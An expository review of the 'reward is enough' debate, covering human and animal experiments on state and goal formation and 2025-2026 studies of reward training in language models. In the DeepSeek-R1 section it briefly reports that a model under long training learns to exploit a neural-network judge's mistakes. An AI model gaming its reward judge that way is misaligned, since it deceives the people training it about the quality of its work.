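When Hanson said that *Reward is enough* should have explained how an agent makes models of the world, Sutton answered, "the paper is about the problem". He said that reward is enough for the problem, not for the solution. Sotala, following a textbook that Sutton co-wrote, had given the same reply earlier.

The two replies lead to a dilemma. If reinforcement learning is a mechanism, such as Q-learning, it is a definite account of how learners work, but it does not explain where their states and actions come from. If it is a problem that any successful learner solves by whatever means, it leaves nothing out, but only because it no longer specifies how learners work. A defender who switches between these meanings as needed can make the theory seem both specific and complete.

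Sutton gives a substantive defence of the second option. He appeals to David Marr, a vision scientist who held that we can explain a system at three levels: what it computes and why, the method and representations it uses, and its physical parts. Sutton thinks that AI researchers have neglected the first level, where he places reinforcement learning.

An explanation at that level can be good. If we know that a machine adds, we can predict that 7 and 5 will give 12 without examining its mechanism, and we understand why a shopkeeper bought it. But we can predict this only because we know exactly what adding is. Similarly, "it maximises its chance of winning at chess" explains and predicts much of what AlphaZero does. "It maximises satiation" predicts some of what a squirrel does, since we can find out how hungry the squirrel is before we watch it. But "it maximises reward", said of a person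 who takes up dancing, predicts nothing until somebody specifies the reward. Sutton therefore escapes the dilemma in cases where we know the reward independently, but he succeeds less the closer the case is to human intelligence, which he most wants to explain.

He also doesn't stay at the first level. His list of what belongs there includes learning a model and looking for a value function, an estimate of future reward. These are ways to get reward, and an agent could do without either of them, as a population does when evolution keeps whichever behaviours leave the most offspring. A theory that includes them makes claims about the mechanism, so Loosemore's questions about the mechanism are fair.

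The conjecture about learning is bolder than the hypothesis and could be false, but it would be hard to refute in practice because it is about *powerful* learners in *rich* environments. If a program fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that the program was too weak or its world too simple. Silver and colleagues also allow that a good agent may need algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. To make the conjecture testable, they would have to name an algorithm, which would mean defending a mechanism again.

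The commenter's two-part model avoids the dilemma more cleanly because it includes a claim about mechanism beyond the reward rule. U-Tree and MuZero avoid it for the same reason, since their designers specified in detail how the learner forms its states. The learner's performance then depends on both the reward and the machinery, and researchers can measure each contribution to some extent by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Engineers can do this quickly with a program. It is much harder with animals and people, because a researcher would have to find out whether their ways of dividing up the world change when the rewards do, or existed before any reward depended on them.

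## Experiments on how animals and people form states and goals, 2012 to 2026

In a game from Yael Niv's laboratory at Princeton University, people repeatedly choose between three pictures, for instance a red triangle with dots, a green square with waves and a yellow circle with plaid. Only one feature matters in each game, say red. The red picture then earns a point 75% of the time it is chosen, and each of the others earns one 25% of the time. After about 30 choices a new game starts and a different feature matters. The players know that the feature has changed, but not what the new one is. In each game they have to work out which part of the picture to treat as the state.

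### Finding the feature that matters

Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, used this game to study how people find the target. Three colours, three shapes and three textures make 27 possible pictures. A player who kept a separate entry for each would learn nothing about a red square from a red triangle. People's choices fitted a different model better, in which the player keeps a value V for each of the nine features and adds up three of them to judge a picture. After each choice, the values of the chosen picture's features change by

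V(feature) ← V(feature) + η [ R − V(chosen picture) ]

where R is the point won or missed and η (eta) is the learning rate. The values of all other features shrink towards 0.

Suppose that η is 0.1 and that the values of features not in the chosen shape halve on each trial. After a player wins a point with the red triangle with dots, red, triangle and dots each have a value of 0.1. The player then wins with a red square with waves. The model's prediction was 0.1, so the error is 0.9. Red rises to 0.19, the highest value, while square and waves rise to 0.09 and triangle and dots fall to 0.05.

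A perfect statistician would instead keep a probability for each of the nine features. After the same two wins, the probability would be 36% for red and 12% each for triangle, dots, square and waves. The first model, by contrast, favours the square over the triangle because the square's win was more recent.

Geana and Niv (2014), in *Causal Model Comparison Shows That Human Representation Learning Is Not Bayesian*, tested which of two models describes people better. Each of 25 students played 52 games. After the first 12, a computer fitted both models to the student's choices. In each of the remaining 40, it used one of the models to estimate, during play, which colour, shape and texture the student currently favoured. Some games were designed to help the student by putting the three favourites into three different pictures, so that each choice tested only one of them. Others were designed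 to hinder the student by putting all three into the same picture. Neither arrangement should have its intended effect if the estimate of the favourites is wrong.

Students learned about 30% more games with help than with hindrance when the guesses came from the reinforcement model, but there was no reliable difference when the guesses came from the statistical model. This result is better evidence than a good fit to past choices, because the experimenters used the model to change what people learned. However, it counts against only one particular statistical model, and the paper's title claims more than that.

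Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, followed people's attention with eye tracking and brain scans. Attention limited what people learned about, and what they had learned drew their attention. If someone attends only to colour, the state contains only colour, and shape and texture affect neither choice nor learning. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* describes a variant of this experiment in which people built their own pictures. Their behaviour partly fitted gradual learning about features and partly fitted more deliberate testing of one hypothesis after another.

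So people do use reward to form states by trial and error. But the experimenters had already divided the pictures into colour, shape and texture, and had told people that exactly one of these three dimensions mattered. Picking one of nine features takes about 3.2 bits of information, and resembles how Samuel's checkers program chose from his list. Even this was hard for the 25 people whom Leong and colleagues tested, who learned on average only 11.3 of their 25 games.

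Nobody can give a rat such instructions. In *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task*, Aluisi, Rubinchik and Morris (2018) trained rats with cues that combined a place, a smell and a visual feature, and also attributed the learning to attention to particular dimensions. The rats at least had to discover for themselves that smells were worth considering, although the experimenters had chosen cues that rats can easily tell apart.

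### Where the brain keeps the current state

Players of Niv's game can see all the features on the screen. The rat at the T-junction had a harder problem, because it had to remember a light it could no longer see. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014) complain that most reinforcement models assume the animal "magically knows" the right states. They propose that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain just above the eyes, holds a label for the current state, and that animals need it most when they can't tell which state they are in from their senses alone.

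In a 1969 experiment, monkeys chose repeatedly between two options, with a five-second wait between choices. The reward was always for the option they had not chosen the time before. Healthy monkeys chose correctly about 90% of the time, while monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex were still at chance after 2,000 trials. In a later experiment without the wait, monkeys with the same kind of damage learned to alternate.

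A learner that can't remember its last choice has only one state. If it chooses the first option with probability p each time, its chance of a reward is 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. The rat whose state is only its location had the same problem. Since the damaged monkeys could learn without the wait, Wilson and colleagues conclude that the damage had removed a state but left their learning from reward intact.

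They explain another old result in the same way. Damaged monkeys learned the first location of a food reward as fast as healthy ones, but were slower to adjust each time experimenters switched it between left and right. On this account, a healthy monkey has one state for "food on the left" and another for "food on the right", each with its own entries, so after a switch it can return to what it had learned. A monkey with only one state has to unlearn the old preference every time.

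Wilson and colleagues modelled the healthy monkeys with two states and the damaged ones with one because those choices reproduce the scores, so an argument based on the scores alone could be circular. They therefore also used recordings from dopamine neurons, whose firing follows the prediction error.

The recordings came from rats that fetched drinks from two wells. One well gave a drink after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds, and after 60 trials the wells swapped. A rat that tells the wells apart should be surprised when the slow one suddenly delivers quickly. If both wells are the same state for the rat, the swap should not surprise it, because half of its drinks come quickly both before and after. The 30 neurons from healthy rats fired strongly just after the swap and less as the rats got used to it, while the firing of the 50 neurons from rats with damage did not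 change. The damage was on one side of the brain only and both groups behaved alike, so a difference in behaviour can't explain the result.

Another prediction seemed to fail. When one well began giving two drops of juice and the other went down to one, the damaged rats should again have shown no surprise, but their neurons responded. Wilson and colleagues found that the experimenters had sometimes added a third drop for rats that were losing interest, which raised the average. They saw signs of this in 13 of the 14 recordings they examined. The explanation is plausible, but they found it after the prediction had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment without the extra drop.

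Neurons in the region also seem to respond more to what matters for the task than to what the animal senses. When rats could tell from the identity of a smell whether they would get a drink, about 77% of the recorded neurons responded differently to different smells. In a second task, the rats had to judge whether a smell matched the previous one. Only 15% of neurons then responded differently to different smells, while 63% responded differently to matches and non-matches.

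In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, Schuck, Cai and colleagues tested the proposal on people. Participants saw a face and a house laid over each other and judged whether one of them was old or young. They judged the same category until the age changed, then switched to the other. To know what to do next, they had to keep track of the category and age on the current and previous trials, which makes 2⁴ = 16 states. Schuck and colleagues used brain scans to infer the parts of the state that were not visible on the screen, and only the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about all of them. Participants whose states were easier to infer from activity there made fewer mistakes.

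But the orbitofrontal cortex may represent value as well as a map of the task. Zhou, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Rat orbitofrontal ensemble activity contains multiplexed but dissociable representations of value*, found both the structure of the task and the expected value in the activity of the same groups of neurons. They suggest that the two may be ends of a continuum that depends on how complex the task is.

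Knowing where the brain keeps a state doesn't tell us how the state got there. In Schuck's experiment, participants got the states from the experimenters' explanation of the rules, and the task involved no rewards. People can evidently acquire 16 states from a few sentences. A theory that builds states out of rewards can't account for this without adding something about language.

### When a new state begins

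Experiments on fear in rats suggest how an animal might create a state by itself. Rats that have learned to expect a shock after a tone freeze when they hear it. If the shocks stop, the rats gradually stop freezing, but the fear returns after a rest or a single reminder shock. One explanation is that the rat assigns the tones without shocks to a new state and leaves what it learned about the old state unchanged.

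Samuel Gershman and colleagues reasoned that a rat would be less likely to start a new state if nothing changed abruptly, so they made the shocks gradually rarer instead of stopping them at once. Rats in the gradual condition showed no return of fear after a rest or a reminder, whereas rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly did. We would expect this if a rat starts a new state when its experience differs enough from what the old state led it to predict.

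Gershman and Niv found something similar in people who guessed how many circles were on a screen and then learned the true number. The circles in each display were all one colour, and blue displays averaged 65 circles. When displays in the other colour averaged 35, people's guesses for blue stayed close to 65. When the others averaged 55, guesses for blue moved towards 60, the average of all the displays. People seem to have kept two states when the colours differed a lot in number and merged them when they differed little.

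Hutter's formula, which penalises extra states, favours the same policy. Nobody told the participants that colour mattered, so they worked out more of the states for themselves than the players of Niv's game did. Unlike U-Tree, which splits a state only when rewards differ, they could use any difference in what they were predicting. A learner that can do this could also form states in a maze without food, as Tolman's rats apparently did.

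### How much of learning from reward is memory

In 2012, Anne Collins and Michael Frank studied how much the reward rule itself contributes when people learn from reward, whereas the experiments described so far were about what a learner adds to that rule. People saw one picture at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each. The number of pictures to learn at once varied from two to six.

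Plain Q-learning keeps separate entries for each picture, so it predicts that the number of pictures should not matter when people are compared after equally many tries at each one. With α = 0.1, five rewarded presses bring an entry to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, whether there are two pictures to learn or six. But people needed more tries per picture when there were more pictures. With large sets, they also did worse the longer it had been since they last saw the picture.

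Both effects are typical of working memory, which holds a few things for a short time. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slower reward rule. If a researcher fits the reward rule alone, people with two pictures will seem to have a higher learning rate than people with six, when in fact they remember which key was right. Collins warns in her encyclopedia article that reinforcement models are flexible enough to fit the effects of other kinds of memory, which can then be mistaken for reinforcement learning.

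She later went further and reanalysed seven sets of data from tasks of this kind, with 594 people in all. The best account again had working memory as its fast part, but the slow part was no longer a reward rule. It was a habit, which grows stronger whenever a person presses a certain key for a certain picture, whatever happens afterwards:

H(picture, key) ← H(picture, key) + α [ 1 − H(picture, key) ]

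This formula does not include reward. The main evidence for it is that people with many pictures to learn tended to repeat keys that had already failed, as they would out of habit. A reward rule would have made those keys less attractive.

People can learn the right keys from a habit that also strengthens wrong ones, because working memory leads them to press the right keys more often. Suppose someone remembers the right key often enough to press it four times out of five. The habit for that key then gets four times as many boosts as the habits for the two wrong keys together, and after a while the person can rely on it without remembering anything.

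This is close to what Loosemore claimed, since memory and habit produce the learning that psychologists had credited to a reward rule. Reward is still necessary, because without feedback working memory would have no right answers to hold, and habit would strengthen whatever the person happened to press. The task also makes memory unusually useful, because each picture has one right key and the feedback is always true. Remembering the last outcome is much less useful when rewards are uncertain and the learner needs many trials to average them. Collins herself considers the evidence for a dopamine teaching signal strong.

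### Goals that turn images into rewards

In the tasks with keys and pictures, the reward was the word "correct" or a point, not food. In 2022, Samuel McDougle, Collins and others tested whether an abstract image could also serve as a reward. They told people that a certain image was the goal, and people then learned which choices tended to produce it. The images were new to them, so the images can't have become rewarding by appearing with food or money in the past.

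The goal images nevertheless worked as rewards and produced signals in the brain's reward circuits like those that points produce. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in holding a goal in mind, appeared to help shape those signals. McDougle and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex determines which outcomes the older reward system registers as successes, which would let people learn by reinforcement to reach almost any goal they can represent.

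This experiment addresses a weakness in Sutton's defence of "reward is enough": nobody knows what people's rewards are. The experimenters chose the reward, so they knew what it was before the learning began. But because they chose it, the experiment can't explain where goals come from when there is no experimenter. The participants also had some prior reason to cooperate, such as payment or politeness, which a complete account would have to include.

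Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied goals that people make up themselves. They let people explore a simulated room with balls, blocks, furniture and a bin, and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated about a hundred of these games into short computer programs. Each program takes a record of what the player did and returns a score, so it is a reward function based on a game that a participant invented.

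For example, a player might get a point for each ball thrown from the bed into the bin. The program has to check that the player was on the bed while holding the ball, that the ball then flew freely, and that it came to rest in the bin. Most of the program's parts, such as "holding", "in" and "on", also appear in other games. This suggests how people can have an enormous number of possible goals without having inherited or learned each one separately.

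Davidson and colleagues also built a model that learned what human games have in common and put together new ones. People who rated the games could not tell the model's from the human ones when the two were of similar kinds. Like the artificial agents that set their own goals, the model started from a vocabulary that researchers had written. It also learned from human examples which combinations make a good game. Its success is therefore good evidence about how people put goals together, but weaker evidence about why they care about reaching them.

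### States that depend on the goal

Someone playing the ball game has to notice whether they are on the bed when they throw, but someone only tidying the room can ignore this because all that matters is getting the ball into the bin. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, build a theory on how what a person needs to notice depends on their goal. In their example, a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, and a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give off heat.

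They start from an experience h, which is a sequence of observations and actions, and define a goal g as a preference between experiences. (Strictly, the preference is between probability distributions over experiences, because the same behaviour can turn out in different ways.) Two experiences belong to the same state if the goal favours neither over the other. In symbols,

S_g = Δ(H) / ∼_g

where H is the set of all finite experiences, Δ(H) the set of probability distributions over them, and ∼_g means "equally good for goal g". The slash divides the whole set into groups of equals, and each group is a state. Amir and colleagues call these states telic, from the Greek word for "goal". A new goal produces a new set of states without further instructions, so the designer would have to supply one thing instead of two.

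As an illustration, they used records of rats choosing between two wells and described each rat's goal by three weights, for preferring large drinks over small ones, short waits over long ones, and the right side over the left. They looked for the weights that made the rat's behaviour score highest. Real rats got larger weights for large drinks and short waits than simulated rats that chose at random. In one rat they examined closely, reaction times varied with its telic state but not consistently with the number of trials it had done.

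The weights come from the same choices they are supposed to explain, which Meehl would have objected to. The reaction times are a better test because they are a separate measurement, but a close look at one rat is only preliminary evidence. The researchers had also decided beforehand which three things a rat might care about.

A more basic difficulty is that a useful set of states has to separate situations that call for different actions, even when they are equally good, and telic states can fail to do this. If the goal of the rat in the T-maze is to collect as many rewards as possible, a rat that has seen the left light and a rat that has seen the right light are in the same telic state at the junction, because both have collected nothing on this trial and their experiences are equally good. A rat that chooses its turn by that state alone scores 0.5 again. Grouping situations by the reward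 the rat can still get would not help either, since a rat that turns correctly gets a reward of 1 in both.

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping discards information and need not satisfy the Markov condition. In the first part of their theory, the learner chooses its actions based on its whole history and uses the telic states only as targets. This avoids the difficulty but leaves the problem that histories never repeat. The goal narrows down which distinctions could matter, but to find the ones that do, the learner also needs information about the effects of its actions, the kind that U-Tree gathered from experience.

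### What pigeons learn without any of this

Learning may not require attention, working memory or invented goals. Crair describes a 1964 study in which pigeons got food for pecking at photographs of people. They soon picked out the right photographs, including some in which the people were partly hidden. Nobody has managed to write down a rule for what a person looks like in a photograph, but the pigeons learned to pick out the photographs without one.

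Edward Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent decades making such tasks harder. In 2015 he and colleagues showed pigeons magnified images of breast tissue and rewarded them with food for pecking one button for cancer and another for healthy tissue. The birds went from 50% correct on the first day to about 85% after two weeks, and did well on images they had not seen. In 2023 his group used abstract patterns, such as lines that varied in width and angle. The birds improved from about 55% correct to 95% on the easier categories, and from 55% to 68% on a harder one. A simple computer model that formed associations and corrected its errors could reproduce this kind of learning.

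The strategy that people used in Niv's game fails on some of these categories. If the right answer depends on width and angle together, a learner that attends to only one of them will make mistakes. Experiments by J. David Smith and others found that people learn categories based on a single dimension faster than those that combine two, while pigeons learn both equally fast. Selective attention is therefore one way to form states, but pigeons can form them without it.

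This is the best case for the associative view, and its supporters extend it to machines. The biologist Johan Lind describes an "associative learning paradox": biologists dismiss association as too simple to explain clever animals, while computer scientists celebrate it for producing clever programs. Crair argues that a program trained by reinforcement needs only search and memory, and that describing what it does as reasoning is a mistake. If so, the objection has exaggerated how much intelligence it takes to formulate a problem. The experimenter who rewarded the pigeons had to know which photographs contained people, but did not have to tell the birds what to look for.

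The comparison is fair for the learning rule, but the rule works on what the pigeon sees, which is not a grid of pixels. A person can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and in any clothes, so no single pixel predicts food. The pigeon must associate food with features that stay much the same from one photograph to the next. Its visual system, shaped by evolution and earlier experience, supplies these features. A neural network such as DQN has to learn comparable features during training, which is one reason it needs so many more trials.

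Wasserman's own results show how much depends on those features. His group also trained pigeons on mammograms. The birds learned to detect clusters of tiny bright specks that were a sign of cancer, and could do so in new images. When the sign was a suspicious mass, which human radiologists also find difficult, the birds memorised the training images and failed on new ones. Food rewarded the right answer in both tasks, so the reward can't account for the difference. The masses, unlike the specks, apparently did not look alike to a pigeon from one image to the next.

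## Whether reward training creates abilities in language models or selects them, 2025 and 2026

Language models offer a better test than any animal of Roitblat's claim that rewards select among alternatives but cannot create them. Although researchers cannot copy a pigeon before training it, they can keep a copy of a language model from before its reward training and later give the copy and the trained model the same problems.

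Companies build a language model in stages, with pretraining first and reward training later. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in trillions of tokens of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, including a mathematics problem, though its solution is often wrong.

### The text so far as the state

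In reward training, the state is the question and whatever the model has written so far in reply. An action is the choice of the next token from a fixed list, often of more than 100,000. The next state is that text plus the chosen token, so the model has no transition function to learn. The policy is the network, which gives every token on the list a probability. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the program on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, point out that this reward arrives only at the end of a long answer, so it doesn't distinguish the good steps from the bad ones.

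This formulation leaves the designer with much less to decide about states and actions. The state contains the whole history, as in *Reward is enough*, and pretraining has already taught the network which histories to treat alike. The tokens can spell out any written answer, so nobody has to guess which actions a problem will need. (People still write the questions and the checkers.)

Without pretraining, learning from this reward would be hopeless, because the model would have to produce a rewarded output by chance. Pretraining is a very large-scale version of Loosemore's extra machinery. Loosemore also thought that reward becomes pointless once this machinery is in place, which researchers can now test by measuring what reward adds to a base model.

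### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1*. Their company, DeepSeek, had pretrained a base model with 671 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. They then trained it by reward alone, without first having it imitate worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between two tags, separate from the answer. Guo and colleagues did not use another neural network as the judge, because they had found that a model under long training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

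For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training procedure compared each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the other 15 by calculating

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

and made every token in the answer more likely if A was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and leave the format aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets 3.87. If none is right, all 16 rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that question, a limitation that *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes as a cause of stagnation. A model that is right 5% of the time will produce 16 wrong answers in a row on 44% of its tries at a question. At a success rate of 0.1%, this happens on 98% of them.

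Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

Guo and colleagues describe this result in two ways. In the main text, they say that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". In an appendix, they say that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then identify and improve the good ones. They add that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% fits both descriptions, because the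 base model may have been unable to solve the newly solved problems or may have solved them only rarely.

### Many attempts instead of one

To separate these possibilities, researchers let both models try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% success rate on a problem will usually fail on a single attempt, but the probability that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. A model can therefore score low on single attempts and still have an ability that shows up over many.

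Suppose that a test has two problems, and that reward training makes a model very good at one of them and hopeless at the other:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After reward training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as good on a single attempt, yet it can solve only half as many problems.

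Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During another model's training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

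With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer to 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident.

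They also used perplexity to measure how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. This supports the view that reward had increased the frequency of a kind of solution the base model already produced, although the check covered only two AIME problems.

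Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They conclude that a teacher can add new ways of reasoning and that current reward training does not. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had also had extensive reward training. What it passed on may have come from its much larger base model, from reward training or from both, so this comparison can't show that reward training adds nothing.

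### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reward training could eventually carry a model past its base model. Later in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that it could. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model outperformed its base model over a wide range of k and solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

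Reward could do this even though a model can't receive a reward for an answer it never gives, because the model can learn on short problems what it needs for long ones. If each problem is a chain of steps and a base model takes each step correctly half of the time, it solves a three-step problem on 12.5% of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has about an 88% chance of containing a success to learn from. The same model solves a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of containing a success.

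Now suppose training on the short problems raises the model's reliability to 95% per step, and the long problems use the same kinds of step. The model then solves a twenty-step problem with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, on a single attempt. At each step, reward only made the model more likely to choose an option that it already chose half of the time. But the base model would almost never have written the full twenty-step solutions.

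Whether reward "selects" or "creates" therefore depends partly on the unit. Skinner and MacCorquodale could not say whether "a needle in a haystack" is one response or several, and it is equally unclear whether a twenty-step proof is one unit or twenty. If the unit is the step, reward selected steps the model could already produce, but if it is the whole proof, reward created something new for all practical purposes. Someone who rewards a typing program for each correct letter of a poem must already know the poem. In this example, nobody had to know the solution to the long problem in order to reward progress towards it, although somebody did have to supply short problems of the right kind.

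*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this possibility, arguing that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. It attributes the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results to a lack of successes to learn from on problems just beyond the model's reach, where progress would matter most.

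### Random rewards

A reward can select good answers only if it is related to their quality. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed this connection and found that one family of models improved anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, it scored 49.4%.

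| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers. But Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little from misleading or random rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

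Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solution as a computer program, which it cannot run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with random rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. As a rough check, if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a rise in code from 65% to 90% would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Using code every time would have raised it only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, so something else must have contributed.

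A similar account applies to correct rewards. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sorted a Qwen model's solutions by their pattern of reasoning and found that reward training made the most successful patterns more common. Each pattern's success rate stayed about the same on some tasks, as one would expect if reward only changes how often the model uses each pattern.

Random rewards tend to strengthen whatever a model was already likely to write, even though they push every answer up about as often as down. In the 2026 revision of their work, Shao and colleagues attribute this bias to clipping, which limits how far training may move a token's probability in one round, for example to within 20% of its old value. If the probability has risen above the upper limit, the procedure ignores further pushes up but still accepts pushes down. If it has fallen below the lower limit, the procedure does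 the opposite. For a token whose old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so the procedure never ignores a push up, but it still ignores further pushes down once the probability falls below 0.68.

### Remembered test problems

That explanation leaves open why the likely tokens led to right answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without being given the whole question. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after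 the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

They then randomly generated arithmetic problems, such as a chain of ten additions, multiplications and divisions, that could not have been in any model's training data. On these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and accuracy collapsed when only errors were rewarded. This is strong evidence that rewards have to be informative when the model hasn't memorised the answer. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this conclusion. On the 2025 AIME problems, which were written after the models' training text, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

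The arithmetic experiment also bears on whether reward can create an ability. After training with the correct reward, Qwen's average score exceeded the original model's best score from 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen had transferred its skill at single steps of arithmetic to longer chains, much as in the twenty-step example. But 16 attempts are few, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more to match the trained models. Llama, trained with the same correct reward, did not exceed its original best score from 16 attempts.

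Nor did the reward work until Wu and colleagues had redesigned it. The answers had many decimal places, so a reward for an exact match almost never came. They replaced it with

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,585.6 earns about 0.8 and an answer of 8,500 about 0.5. The designers had to know that being nearly right is a sign of progress in arithmetic. This is often true of long calculations and rarely true of proofs.

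Memorization may not explain every gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues report such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They also calculate that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach a model anything, although clipping does make the model's answers more uniform. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that misleading rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic puzzle. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization explanation by identifying layers that seem to switch a Qwen model from reasoning to recalling a stored answer. The cause is still disputed, but none of these explanations depends on the random reward containing information about mathematics, which it does not.

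Changing the prompt can have almost as large an effect as reward training, without changing the model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from Shao's group, reports that placing irrelevant text before the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% by putting one solved problem in the prompt. Whatever a prompt brings out must already have been in the model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in an online critique of such experiments, argue that anyone claiming to have improved reasoning by reward should at least beat the score that examples in the prompt achieve without any training. Wang and colleagues' reward training on that single problem did beat it, though the model evidently had much of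 the ability beforehand.

### Four words in a hundred

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to find out which of a model's choices reward training had improved (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*). They removed training problems that duplicated their older test problems, then trained a small Qwen model by reward. Its accuracy on single attempts at 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

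They then let the base model and the trained model write answers together. The base model wrote each token unless the two models disagreed about which token was best, in which case the trained model wrote it. The models disagreed on about 4% of the tokens, or some 250 in an average answer of 6,200. The combination scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from reward training.

Some of the borrowed tokens were trivial. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with this word and then continue alone, it scored 13.2%, recovering about a third of the gain. This hardly counts as a new mathematical ability. Presumably the word leads the model to a longer, more careful kind of answer that it had learned in pretraining.

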